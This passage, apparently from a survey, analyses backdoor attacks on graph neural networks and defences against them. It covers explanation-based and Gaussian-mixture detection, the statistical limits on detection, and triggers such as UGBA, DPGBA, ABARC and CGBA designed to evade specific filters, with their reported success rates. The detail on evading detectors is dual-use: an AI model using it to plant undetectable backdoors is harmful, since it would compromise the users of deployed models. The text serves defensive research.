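Downer, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Securing GNNs*, also search the training set, but conclude that explanatory subgraphs alone are unreliable. On a poisoned MUTAG graph, GNNExplainer kept all six edges of the trigger, but on a graph from the citation dataset DBLP it kept only one of six. They therefore collect other information from the explanation process, including the explainer's loss curve, which shows how quickly GNNExplainer's optimisation settles.

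| Metric | What it measures | Expected in a poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | The highest class probability | Higher |
| Explainability | Fidelity minus infidelity, much as in ES | Higher |
| Connectivity | How densely the original graph links the explanation's nodes | Higher |
| Subgraph node degree variance | The spread of node degrees within the explanation | Different |
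| Node degree variance | The spread of node degrees in the whole graph | Higher |
| Elbow | The step at which the explainer's loss falls fastest | Earlier |
| Curvature | The rescaled loss at that step | Higher |

The last two expectations reverse for two-node triggers, so for these metrics Downer and colleagues use the distance from the clean average, in standard deviations. The defender computes all seven metrics on a clean set, by default 50 graphs, and sets each threshold at the 75th percentile, or the 25th if poisoned graphs are expected to score lower. The defender then flags any graph with at least $k$ metrics beyond their thresholds. Later papers call this method GNNsecurer and use it as a baseline.

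Downer and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged graphs that are poisoned with the share of poisoned graphs that the method flags. Over 529 attacks with random triggers, the average F1 peaked at 0.794 with three votes. The best average for a single dataset was 0.908, on PROTEINS, a set of protein structures labelled as enzymes or non-enzymes. They also attacked their own method by training a generator to add edges that GNNExplainer would rate as unimportant. Across 85 such attacks, the best average was 0.727, so evading the explanation tool helped the attacker only somewhat. Detection generally worked better when the attack was stronger.

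An expanded version of the paper covers more attacks and reports higher F1 scores than XGBD and Jiang and Li's method in 34 of 36 combinations of attack and dataset. But these scores depend heavily on how many of the tested graphs were poisoned. When the paper's method required all seven votes to flag a graph, it flagged almost none, so its accuracy was roughly the share of clean graphs, which is enough to estimate the F1 score of a detector that flags every graph.

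| Attack | Average F1 with the best $k$ | Estimated F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| Random triggers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Triggers at unimportant locations (LIN) | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Trained to evade the explainer | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Gradient-guided edge changes (TRAP) | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Motif-Backdoor | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Clean-label | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The method did clearly better than flagging every graph against the first three attacks, but hardly better against Motif-Backdoor. The clean-label attack puts triggers only into graphs that already belong to the target class, so it never changes a label. The method's F1 against this attack is the highest in the table, but about 87% of the graphs in that test were poisoned, and flagging every graph would have scored higher.

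In a more realistic training set, false alarms would be the main problem. Each threshold is set so that about a quarter of clean graphs fall beyond it. If the seven votes were independent, 24% of clean graphs would get at least three votes. If 50 of 1,000 training graphs were poisoned, the defender would then flag about 230 clean graphs and at most 50 poisoned ones. The votes are not independent, so the actual number of false alarms could be higher or lower.

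After finding poisoned graphs, a defence must still remove the backdoor. Neither Guan and colleagues nor Downer and colleagues report the ASR of a model retrained without the flagged graphs. The graphs a detector misses may be enough to plant the backdoor again, especially since Xi and colleagues' attack needed only 1% of the data.

### Natural subgraphs that behave like triggers

All these defences assume that a trigger influences the prediction more than any natural subgraph does. That is plausible when clean evidence is spread out, but some classes depend on one small pattern. The survey's experiments test the assumption directly, although they were meant to compare explanation methods. In the artificial dataset BA-2Motifs, each graph contains one of two small patterns, which alone determines its class, and no graph has a backdoor. Using SubgraphX with 30% of each graph as the explanation,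 *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* reports an average fidelity of 0.864 and an infidelity of 0.069, so the average ES is about 0.80, close to the maximum of 1. The average ES is about 0.47 for BBBP, a set of real molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain from the blood.

On data like BA-2Motifs, Jiang and Li's threshold would have to be above 0.80, and many triggers could score below it and go undetected. If the trusted set contained no graphs with a decisive pattern, the threshold would be lower, but the defender would then flag clean graphs and delete the evidence for their correct labels. For example, a nitro group, which consists of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms, can make a molecule mutagenic. Ying and colleagues found that GNNExplainer picks out nitro groups in ordinary molecules. A filter that deleted the group could cause the model to classify a dangerous compound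 as safe. A search of the training set could similarly discard the clearest examples of the mutagenic class.

The MUTAG experiments probably would not have revealed this problem. Guan and colleagues describe the dataset as a collection of nitroaromatic compounds, so every molecule should contain a nitro group, and having one can't by itself separate the two classes.

A defender cannot use influence to distinguish a backdoor from a legitimate rule of the same form, because in both cases the model has learned that a small pattern implies a label, and deleting the pattern changes the answer. A trusted clean set could help if the defender compared the explanations, since a nitro group would recur in clean molecules and a rare trigger would not. But Jiang and Li compare only the scores, and comparing the patterns would make the defense rely on rarity again.

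The measurements are also weak because deleting most of a graph leaves an input unlike anything in the training data. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) treats this shift as a problem for fidelity scores, and *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) warns that it can create artificial evidence. Zhang and colleagues' smoothing experiment had already shown how badly an ordinary GNN can behave on heavily thinned graphs. A model might give a fragment the target label only because it tends to give that label to unfamiliar inputs. Even a correct explanation may be incomplete, since one graph can have several. *DMGNN* (2024) notes this about counterfactual explanations, which identify changes that would flip the label.

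### Access and computing time

GNNExplainer and integrated gradients need gradients, so the defender must normally have the model itself. Jiang and Li's method also needs a clean set, while Yuan and colleagues' method does not. XGBD needs the whole training set and the means to train a helper model, but no clean data. Downer and colleagues' method needs both the training set and clean graphs, although 20 clean graphs worked about as well as 50.

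SubgraphX can work from class probabilities alone, but it must query the model many times. In Guan and colleagues' tests, XGBD with SubgraphX took 26 seconds per graph on MUTAG and 88 seconds on ENZYMES. At the ENZYMES rate, processing 600 graphs one after another takes nearly 15 hours. PGExplainer, which trains a separate network to produce explanations, took about one second per graph, but it needs access to the model's internals. A customer who gets only labels from an online service can't compute fidelity or infidelity as defined here, because both require probabilities.

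## Clustering away trigger nodes and fine-tuning against their features, 2023

A customer who receives only labels from an online service can still examine the node features of the graphs they submit. *Black-Box Graph Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this in a two-phase defence called BloGBaD. The defender first uses a Gaussian mixture model to find suspicious nodes in test graphs and remove their trigger features, then fine-tunes the graph neural network with a penalty that makes it respond less to those features. Of the three graph defences tabulated in the 2024 survey by Yang and colleagues, BloGBaD is the only one that also repairs the network.

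The paper's abstract reports that BloGBaD works across various datasets and attacks, but it gives no attack success rates or accuracies. The survey, which shares three authors with the paper, adds the central assumption that trigger subgraphs usually have different feature distributions from normal graph structure. Neither gives equations. A standard Gaussian mixture shows how such a filter works, though BloGBaD's version may differ.

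### Sorting nodes into two groups

A Gaussian mixture treats data as coming from several bell-shaped distributions, called components. With one component for clean nodes ($C$) and one for trigger nodes ($T$), the probability density of a feature vector $x$ is

$$p(x) = w_C\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_C,\Sigma_C) + w_T\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_T,\Sigma_T)$$

The weights $w_C$ and $w_T$ are the shares of nodes in each group and add up to 1. $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density, with centre $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes the group's spread. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that node $i$ belongs to the trigger group:

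$$r_i = \frac{w_T\,\mathcal{N}(x_i;\mu_T,\Sigma_T)}{w_C\,\mathcal{N}(x_i;\mu_C,\Sigma_C) + w_T\,\mathcal{N}(x_i;\mu_T,\Sigma_T)}$$

Suppose each node in the 30-node graph has a single feature. The 25 clean nodes are centred at 0 and the five trigger nodes at 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A node with the value 3 is one standard deviation from the trigger centre and three from the clean centre, so its density is about 55 times higher under the trigger component. Clean nodes are five times as common, which reduces the odds to about 11 to 1, or a 92% probability that the node belongs to the trigger. A node at 2 is equally far from both centres, but its probability is only 17% because the clean group has the larger weight. The probability reaches 50% at about 2.4. Filtering out every node above that value would remove 94% of trigger nodes and 0.8% of clean ones.

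In practice, the defender doesn't know the centres, spreads or weights. The usual way to estimate them is expectation-maximisation, which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The expectation step computes $r_i$ for every node using the current estimates. The maximisation step then updates the estimates, counting each node towards the trigger group in proportion to $r_i$:

$$w_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i \qquad\qquad \mu_T = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,x_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

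Here $n$ is the number of nodes. The spread is a weighted average of squared distances from the new centre. The clean group gets the same updates with $1-r_i$ in place of $r_i$. In a simple example, all 25 clean nodes are at 0, all five trigger nodes are at 4, and the standard deviation is fixed at 1. If the defender starts with equal weights and guesses centres of 0 and 2, the estimate of the trigger centre converges from 2 to 2.5, then 3.7, then 4.0.

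Expectation-maximisation can settle on a poor solution if the starting guess is bad. One component can also shrink onto a single node, because its density there grows without limit as its spread approaches zero. Software usually prevents this by setting a minimum spread.

The mixture also doesn't reveal which group is malicious. A natural rule is to suspect the smaller group, since a trigger usually makes up a minority of the nodes. *GraphProt*, a later defence that combines filtering with voting, uses this rule.

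After finding the suspicious nodes, the defender could delete them or keep them and overwrite their features. In their abstract, Yang, Li and colleagues describe purifying the nodes' trigger features, whereas the survey describes filtering out anomalous subgraphs. If a trigger combines unusual features with new edges, overwriting the features leaves those edges in place, and they still change how information flows through the graph. Deleting the nodes removes both the features and the edges, but also any clean evidence the nodes carried.

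### Triggers that leave the features unchanged

A mixture fitted to node features can find a trigger only if the trigger changes those features. GTA's triggers do, so they should be easy to find, but Motif-Backdoor and the random attack of Zhang and colleagues only rewire existing nodes. If the features are atom types, these two attacks leave every node's features unchanged, so the mixture cannot detect them.

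The random attack becomes visible if the node features include degree. An average node in an NCI1 molecule has a degree of about 2. Joining five random nodes with a trigger of density 0.8 gives each about three more edges and raises their average degree to about 5. A carbon atom forms at most four bonds, so most of these nodes would stand out. In a social network, where degrees vary far more, a node with three extra edges might look ordinary.

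A defender could also cluster the vectors that the GNN computes for each node, which reflect the edges as well as the raw features. Clustering defences for image models commonly use such internal vectors. But this requires access to the model's internals, which a black-box filter is meant to work without.

### When the groups overlap

The filter becomes much weaker if the attacker moves the trigger closer to the clean data. If the trigger centre is at 1 instead of 4 and everything else is unchanged, a node exactly at that centre is only about 1.6 times as likely under the trigger component as under the clean one. Since clean nodes are five times as common, the probability that the node belongs to the trigger is about 25%, so the filter keeps it.

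The result also depends on whether the defender fits a separate mixture to each graph or one mixture to many pooled graphs. Suppose the defender pools 100 graphs of 30 nodes, and five of them each contain a five-node trigger. Trigger nodes then make up 25 of 3,000 nodes, instead of five of the 30 in a single triggered graph. The table compares the two approaches, assuming the defender has estimated every centre, spread and weight correctly.

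| Data used for the mixture | Trigger centre | Cut-off | Trigger nodes removed | Clean nodes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One triggered graph | 4 | 2.40 | 94% | 0.8% |
| One triggered graph | 1 | 2.11 | 13% | 1.7% |
| 100 graphs, 5 triggered | 4 | 3.19 | 79% | 0.07% |
| 100 graphs, 5 triggered | 1 | 5.28 | Almost none | Almost none |

Pooling makes the filter miss more triggers but delete far fewer clean nodes. The node at 3, which had a 92% probability of belonging to the trigger in a single graph, has only a 31% probability in the pooled data. The estimates are also much better with 3,000 nodes than with 30.

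Real filters would do worse than the results in the table when the groups overlap. With centres at 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the combined distribution has a single peak, so expectation-maximisation is unlikely to recover the true groups from 30 nodes.

More features can help. If a trigger shifts each of 16 independent features by one standard deviation, the centres are $\sqrt{16} = 4$ standard deviations apart, as in the easy example, so an attacker has to match the clean data closely on many features at once. But the defender also has to estimate more parameters. A two-component mixture over 16 features has 305 parameters if the features can be correlated in any way, and still has 65 if the defender assumes that they are independent within each group. Thirty nodes are too few to estimate 305 parameters reliably.

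Some evidence suggests that trigger nodes have unusual features even when attackers try to disguise them. *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* (2025) compared the average features of clean and trigger nodes on PubMed, a citation network, and found sharp differences for every attack it examined, including one designed to make trigger features follow the clean distribution. The paper attributes this to the small neural networks that generate the triggers, which tend to produce unnatural feature values.

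But a filter may be unable to identify individual trigger nodes even when their average differs from that of clean nodes. The average of 25 trigger nodes centred at 1 typically varies by only 0.2, so it would clearly differ from the clean average of 0, but a single node at 1 would still look ordinary. The defender also can't calculate these averages without knowing which nodes belong to the trigger, which is what the defender is trying to find out.

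### Splitting clean graphs

A two-component mixture describes any graph as two groups, even a clean one. Researchers had already met this problem in image classification with Activation Clustering, a defence that groups training examples by their values in the network's last hidden layer. It uses k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means returns two clusters here whether or not the data are poisoned. If a clean graph's nodes form one symmetric group, k-means tends to cut it near the middle, so a filter that always deleted the smaller cluster could remove almost half of the graph.

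If 5% of input graphs contain a trigger, the harm from unnecessarily splitting clean graphs could easily outweigh the filter's benefit. The defender could delete nodes only when the groups are clearly separate. Activation Clustering does something similar with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other cluster.

A defender can also choose the number of components from the data. Later image defences did this with Gaussian mixtures and a criterion that rewards a good fit but penalises extra components. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that the number chosen is very sensitive to the dimension of the data. Graph defenders face the same difficulty, since node features range from a single number, the node's degree, to long vectors describing the words in a document.

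Even a clear separation between clusters doesn't prove that one of them is malicious. In a clean molecule with 24 carbon atoms and six nitrogen or oxygen atoms, the most obvious split by atom type is between carbon and everything else. The smaller cluster may include a nitro group that the correct label depends on.

*GDetox* (Sui, Zhang and colleagues), a paper on defending GNNs trained without labels, describes BloGBaD's filtering as effective but similarly warns that such methods may remove some normal samples and reduce the model's performance.

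### Training the model to ignore trigger features

A filter treats each input separately, and if it misses a trigger, the backdoor works as before. BloGBaD's fine-tuning is meant to weaken the backdoor itself. According to the survey, the method extracts the anomalous trigger features and trains the backdoored GNN to become insensitive to them.

Yang, Li and colleagues describe the loss in the abstract only as having "a penalty regularization for poisoned features". A generic loss of this type, given purely as an illustration, is

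$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(z_\theta(G_i),\,y_i\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert z_\theta(G_i \oplus \hat{\Delta}) - z_\theta(G_i)\big\rVert^2$$

The vector $z_\theta(G_i)$ contains the class scores that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives graph $G_i$, and $n$ is now the number of graphs. The left-hand sum is the ordinary classification loss, which keeps the model accurate. The right-hand sum penalises any change in the scores when the defender inserts the extracted trigger features $\hat{\Delta}$ into each graph, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

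Ordinary fine-tuning on clean graphs has no comparable effect, because the clean data may contain no information about the trigger. For example, a linear classifier might multiply a trigger feature by a weight $w$ and add the result to the target label's score. If the feature is 0 in every clean graph, the gradient of the classification loss with respect to $w$ is zero, so training does not change the attacker's value of $w$.

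The penalty does depend on $w$. If inserting the trigger raises the feature by 4, it changes the score by $4w$ and the penalty is $\lambda(4w)^2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a gradient step size of 0.1, each step multiplies $w$ by 0.68. After ten steps, about 2% of the original weight remains.

In a real GNN, clean and trigger features pass through many of the same weights, so ordinary fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor somewhat, though it may take a lot of data. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* that fine-tuning needs a clean dataset about 20% the size of the training set to bring the attack success rate below 25%. A penalty aimed at the right features could in principle work with less data.

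The penalty can also protect against triggers that the filter misses. Suppose an attacker uses the same trigger in every graph and the filter finds it in seven of ten graphs. Filtering alone leaves the backdoor working in the other three. If the defender extracts the trigger from those seven and trains the model to ignore it, the copies in the other three should stop working too.

This advantage shrinks when triggers vary, as GTA's usually do, because learning to ignore some of them might not protect against the rest. GTA's near-identical trigger nodes on Cora would be an easier case. The filter is also more likely to catch triggers that differ more from clean data, so the ones it extracts are not a representative sample. The model may learn to ignore conspicuous triggers while still responding to subtle ones.

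*No Matter What You Do* (2024) instead reconstructs trigger features from the model's behaviour, then trains the model to forget them. The defender doesn't have to wait for an attacker to submit a trigger, but needs to query or inspect the model to find one.

### When the filter extracts the wrong features

Filtering mistakes become more serious once the defender trains on them. Mistakenly deleting a nitro group affects one molecule, but fine-tuning against the group as a trigger teaches the model to ignore nitro groups in every later molecule.

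The classification loss resists this if the fine-tuning data contain enough molecules for which the nitro group matters. In the linear example, suppose that the feature is legitimate, that the clean data favour a weight of 1, and that the classification loss is $(w-1)^2$. With the same penalty as before, the total loss is lowest at

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + 16\lambda} = \frac{1}{2.6} \approx 0.38$$

The model therefore loses more than half of its response to a useful feature, which lowers its accuracy. The backdoor remains because the weight on the real trigger feature doesn't change, since neither part of the loss depends on it.

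A trigger that overlaps with the clean data causes a mixture of both problems. When the trigger centre was at 1, the single-graph filter removed an average of about 0.67 trigger nodes and 0.44 clean nodes per graph, so about 40% of the extracted nodes would be clean. The extracted nodes would have an average value of about 2.6 because the filter selects only extreme nodes, so their features would exaggerate the trigger. Even correctly extracted features would create a conflict, because clean nodes often have the same values as the trigger and the model may need those values for ordinary classification.

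According to its abstract, BloGBaD does not use the original training set, so the labels $y_i$ must come from another source. The defender might have a small labelled set, or might use the model's predictions on filtered test graphs as labels. In the latter case, a triggered graph that passed through the filter would usually receive the target label, and fine-tuning would then strengthen the association between the trigger and that label.

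A defender with labelled clean graphs can check whether accuracy dropped after fine-tuning, but checking whether the backdoor is gone is harder. If the defender tests the model with the features they extracted, a low attack success rate shows only that the model does not respond to those features, and the real trigger may still work. Unlike a researcher who planted the trigger, a customer cannot measure directly whether it does.

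Later defences for people who have the poisoned training graph, such as *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, use other signals to find poisoned nodes before retraining, so they depend less on unusual features.

### How much access the defence needs

Yang, Li and colleagues call BloGBaD a black-box defence because it works without the training dataset or information about the model's parameters. The description suits the filter well, because the defender can fit a Gaussian mixture to a test graph's features without querying the model. The filter therefore needs less access to the model than explanation methods that use gradients or class probabilities.

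The fine-tuning is harder to describe as black-box, since it changes the model's parameters. But the defender doesn't necessarily have to read them. They could send graphs and a custom loss to a company that hosts the model and have it run the training. If the company accepted only labelled examples, the defender could insert the extracted features into clean graphs and submit these with their correct labels, which would have a similar effect to the penalty. Either way, the defender needs the company's cooperation, which is a weakness if the company, or a contractor it trusted, planted the backdoor.

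In the survey's table, BloGBaD's defender has access to samples and control over training, but no access to the model. Yang and colleagues define a grey-box defence as one with partial insight into the model, including "partial access to training or update processes". BloGBaD fits that definition better than their black-box one. They also list erasing a graph backdoor without model information or graphs as future research. One approach they suggest is to generate artificial graphs by querying the model and then fine-tune it with a constrained loss, which resembles BloGBaD's second phase.

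GraphProt, which shares authors with BloGBaD, takes a stricter view of what a defender can access. It says BloGBaD uses "model structure details" for fine-tuning, and groups it with defences that need either extra clean samples or model parameters. It argues that companies often forbid both kinds of access to protect privacy and intellectual property. A customer with neither could still use BloGBaD's mixture filter but not its fine-tuning, and so would lose any protection against triggers that the filter misses.

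## Triggers made to resemble clean data, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, attackers began designing triggers to resemble clean data on the measurements that filters use. The less triggers differ from clean data on a measurement, the fewer of them a filter using that measurement can catch, and probability theory gives an exact limit on how many.

### How much any filter can catch

Suppose a filter measures something about each part of a graph, such as the similarity of two linked nodes, and flags every part whose value falls in a suspicious set $S$. The share of triggers with values in $S$, written $P_T(S)$, is the filter's detection rate. The share of clean parts with values in $S$, written $P_C(S)$, is its false-alarm rate. The total variation distance is the largest gap between these two rates that any choice of $S$ can produce:

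$$\mathrm{TV}(P_T, P_C) = \max_S \big[P_T(S) - P_C(S)\big] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \big|P_T(x) - P_C(x)\big|$$

The distance is 0 if triggers and clean parts have identical distributions and 1 if they never share a value. By definition, a filter's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most this distance. At a distance of 0.1, a filter with a 5% false-alarm rate catches at most 15% of triggers. If 50 of 1,000 inputs contain a trigger, the filter catches at most seven or eight of them and wrongly flags about 48 clean inputs.

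Filters often catch fewer trigger edges than this limit allows. Suppose 10% of clean edges have low similarity, 30% medium and 60% high, while the shares for trigger edges are 20%, 30% and 50%. The distance between the two distributions is half of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1, which is 0.1. A filter that flags every low-similarity edge catches 20% of trigger edges and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, which reaches the limit. To wrongly flag only 5% of clean edges, the filter would have to flag a random half of the low-similarity edges. It would then catch 10% of trigger edges, while the limit allows 15%.

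Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove an equivalent limit for a defender who knows both distributions exactly, which a real defender does not. They also show that if the data can take infinitely many values, no detector is guaranteed to beat random guessing against every possible attack, even if the defender knows the clean distribution. This is a worst-case result, and they stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios. But a defender has to assume something about the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

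The distance depends on what the filter measures. If a filter uses only atom types and the trigger only rewires existing atoms, the distance is 0. Examining several nodes together can increase it. In the earlier example, with clean nodes centred at 0 and trigger nodes at 1, the distance is 0.38 for a single node and 0.61 for three independent trigger nodes, provided the filter groups the correct three.

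It can also be easier to tell that a training set is poisoned than to find the poisoned examples. Pichler and colleagues show that the limit for recognising a poisoned dataset is at most the expected number of poisoned examples times the distance for one example. With 40 expected poisoned examples and a distance of 0.1, the product is 4, which places no restriction on detection because no distance can exceed 1. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) derives a related limit for methods that check whether the inputs in one class form two groups. The closer the backdoor's distribution is to the clean one, the weaker the evidence for two groups can be.

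### Triggers that resemble their hosts

The pruning filter that removed GTA's triggers from OGB-arxiv is based on the assumption that linked nodes usually have similar features. Dai, Lin and colleagues designed UGBA, the attack in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, to evade this filter. UGBA's trigger nodes have features similar to one another's and to those of the host node they attach to.

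The trigger does not have to be an especially good match, because its edges survive if their cosine similarity is above the filter's cutoff. To remove about 10% of edges, the filter cuts those with a similarity below about 0.1 on Cora, 0.2 on PubMed, 0.4 on Flickr and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. The table gives Dai and colleagues' ASRs, averaged over three types of GNN. The last column is for a stricter filter that also discards the training labels of nodes on the cut edges.

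| Dataset | GTA, no defence | GTA, pruning | UGBA, no defence | UGBA, pruning | UGBA, pruning and discarding labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.3% | 17.6% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% |
| PubMed | 86.6% | 28.1% | 92.3% | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| Flickr | 88.6% | 0.0% | 97.4% | 90.3% | 96.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 75.0% | 0.01% | 96.6% | 93.1% | 91.0% |

On Cora and PubMed, pruning slightly increased UGBA's ASR, perhaps because it cut the host's edges to some clean neighbours and left the trigger attached. Cutting more edges might detach more triggers, but it would also remove more of the evidence for correct labels. On unpoisoned graphs, the 10% cut already lowered accuracy by more than three percentage points on every dataset except PubMed.

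UGBA had one weak result that the averages don't show. On Flickr, its ASR after pruning was 99.9% against a GCN but 72.2% against a graph attention network, with a standard deviation of 27.5 points over five runs. The attack was more consistent elsewhere. It also worked with very small triggers, which leave little for a filter that looks for unusual subgraphs to detect. On OGB-arxiv, the ASR after pruning was 77.7% with one trigger node and 94.5% with two.

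*DMGNN*, by a separate team, reports similar results with a different GNN and 3% of the training data poisoned. After pruning, UGBA still had ASRs of 80% to 91% on the same four datasets, while GTA's fell to between 5% and 33%.

### Triggers with ordinary features

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two feature vectors but ignores their lengths. The vectors (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a similarity of 1, although one is ten times as long. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that UGBA's triggers look ordinary on cosine similarity but have unusually large features. Their outlier filter, which discards the 3% of nodes that an autoencoder reconstructs worst, reduced UGBA's ASR to 0% on all four datasets. Removing essentially every trigger at such a low false-alarm rate implies that the total variation distance in reconstruction error between triggers and clean nodes was close to 1.

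Zhang, Lin and colleagues then built DPGBA, whose triggers break the assumption that trigger nodes are hard to reconstruct. They trained the trigger generator against a detector meant to distinguish its output from typical clean nodes. The table gives their ASRs for a GCN, with three-node triggers and between 10 and 565 poisoned nodes, depending on the dataset.

| Dataset | UGBA, no defence | UGBA, pruning | UGBA, outlier removal | DPGBA, no defence | DPGBA, pruning | DPGBA, outlier removal |
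|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.3% | 95.9% | 0% | 97.7% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| PubMed | 93.1% | 89.1% | 0% | 92.3% | 88.6% | 91.2% |
| Flickr | 96.9% | 99.7% | 0% | 98.8% | 94.7% | 96.0% |
| OGB-arxiv | 99.4% | 93.4% | 0% | 95.6% | 90.4% | 93.2% |

Lowering the outlier filter's threshold would not have made it an effective defense against DPGBA. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, the triggers' reconstruction errors were close to the average for clean nodes, so the filter would have had to discard a large part of the graph to remove them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tried five other outlier detectors, and DPGBA's ASR stayed above 90% against all of them. However, most of these detectors also use autoencoders, so the tests are less varied than they may appear.

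The experiments also don't clearly show that one trigger can pass both filters. Zhang, Lin and colleagues added UGBA's similarity constraint to DPGBA for the pruning test, but the outlier-removal figures are the same as those for DPGBA without the constraint.

Pan, Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. On average, UGBA's triggers resembled their neighbours much more closely than DPGBA's did, which is evidence that the two disguises differ.

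| Dataset | Clean nodes | UGBA trigger nodes | DPGBA trigger nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| PubMed | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Flickr | 0.32 | 0.28 | −0.10 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

DPGBA's trigger nodes have plausible features that don't match those of their neighbors, like a paper on medicine cited only by papers on computer graphics. Pruning should catch many of these triggers on OGB-arxiv, where it cuts edges with a similarity below about 0.8. Yet *DMGNN* reports that DPGBA still had an attack success rate of 88.9% there after pruning. This is hard to explain unless the DMGNN experiments used the version of DPGBA with the added similarity constraint.

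A trigger is therefore "in-distribution" only relative to a particular measurement. DPGBA's triggers are in-distribution when measured by an autoencoder but not when compared with their neighbours, and the reverse is roughly true of UGBA's. Disguising triggers can also create new clues. For example, *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* detects triggers by the fact that they are often too similar. Other defences developed in response use changes in the model's predictions to detect triggers, and one of them reduced DPGBA's ASR to 11–13% in the DMGNN experiments.

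### Plausible values instead of new links

UGBA and DPGBA still attach new nodes to a host. In 2025, two attacks avoided this by hiding the trigger in the features of existing nodes. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ABARC, which has separate versions for graph and node classification.

The graph-level version leaves every edge in place and changes the features of a random fifth of the nodes. The new values must stay within the range found in that graph and have the right type, so an atomic number must be a whole number. The altered graph must also keep a minimum cosine similarity to the original. These constraints defeat filters that check for added edges or impossible values.

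Dong and colleagues tested ABARC against randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over the model's predictions on randomly thinned copies of the graph. To make each copy, they removed 40% of the nodes and set 40% of the remaining nodes' features to zero. The table shows the attack success rates (ASRs) for a GCN.

| Dataset | SBA, no defence | SBA, smoothing | GTA, no defence | GTA, smoothing | ABARC, no defence | ABARC, smoothing |
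|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 98.0% | 75.0% | 99.0% | 87.0% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| PROTEINS | 98.2% | 69.6% | 100% | 89.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Fingerprint | 94.0% | 69.9% | 97.6% | 88.0% | 98.8% | 96.4% |

Across all three datasets and three types of GNN, ABARC's lowest ASR under smoothing was 93.98%, which the abstract rounds to "over 94%". The test sets were small. The PROTEINS figures appear to be based on 56 triggered graphs, so a single graph accounts for 1.8 percentage points.

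Spreading the trigger over more nodes probably explains much of the resistance to smoothing. An average molecule in the AIDS dataset has about 16 atoms, and ABARC changes four of them. If each atom has a 40% chance of deletion, all four disappear from only about 3% of the copies. If one or two altered atoms are enough to activate the backdoor, the model will still assign the target label to most copies.

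A larger trigger also gives a filter more to detect, and ABARC's constraints leave some obvious traces. In Dong and colleagues' worked example, two atoms in a molecule receive the same four feature values, including their coordinates. Each value is plausible, but two atoms can't occupy the same position. A filter that checked for duplicates could find this trigger without knowing about the attack. The similarity constraint may not help much against a filter, because the defender never has the original graph for comparison.

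The node-level version changes 30% of a node's features, chosen for their influence on the prediction, and removes some links to dissimilar neighbours. Under smoothing, its ASR was at least 99.3% on Cora, CiteSeer and Flickr, compared with 73% to 85% for UGBA. But on Cora, where each feature records whether a paper contains a particular word, 30% is about 430 words. If the attack sets all of them to 1, counting the words in each paper might expose it. Dong and colleagues did not test the attack against this kind of outlier filter.

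### Feature-only triggers with correct labels

Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present a less conspicuous attack, CGBA, in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*. CGBA alters 5% of the features of a few training nodes that already belong to the target class. It adds no nodes or edges and changes no labels. This breaks the assumptions that the trigger is a separate subgraph and that poisoned examples carry wrong labels. The attack also limits how far a node's features move from their original values and from those of its neighbours.

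Xia and colleagues tested CGBA against pruning and against a stricter filter that also isolates nodes on suspicious edges. Averaged over four types of GNN, CGBA's ASR stayed between 95.6% and 98.9% on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. The ASR of an earlier feature-only attack with randomly generated values fell from 90.8% to 62.9% on Cora under the stricter filter. Hiding the trigger in features is therefore not enough, because the choice of values also matters. These experiments did not include the reconstruction-based filter that defeated UGBA.

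When the trigger is a separate subgraph, the defender can delete it and classify the host as usual. Even if a filter recognised a feature-only trigger, the defender could not delete the node carrying it, because that is the node that needs a label. The defender would have to restore the altered features or refuse to classify the node.

Some defences that do not depend on rarity also fail against feature-only triggers. Pan, Chen and colleagues tested SPEAR, another attack of this type, against *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, which finds poisoned nodes by dropping edges and checking whether predictions change. The defence kept the ASRs of subgraph attacks below 15%, but SPEAR's stayed above 60%, and above 89% on most datasets. SPEAR adds no trigger edges, so dropping edges changed the predictions for poisoned nodes about as much as for clean ones.

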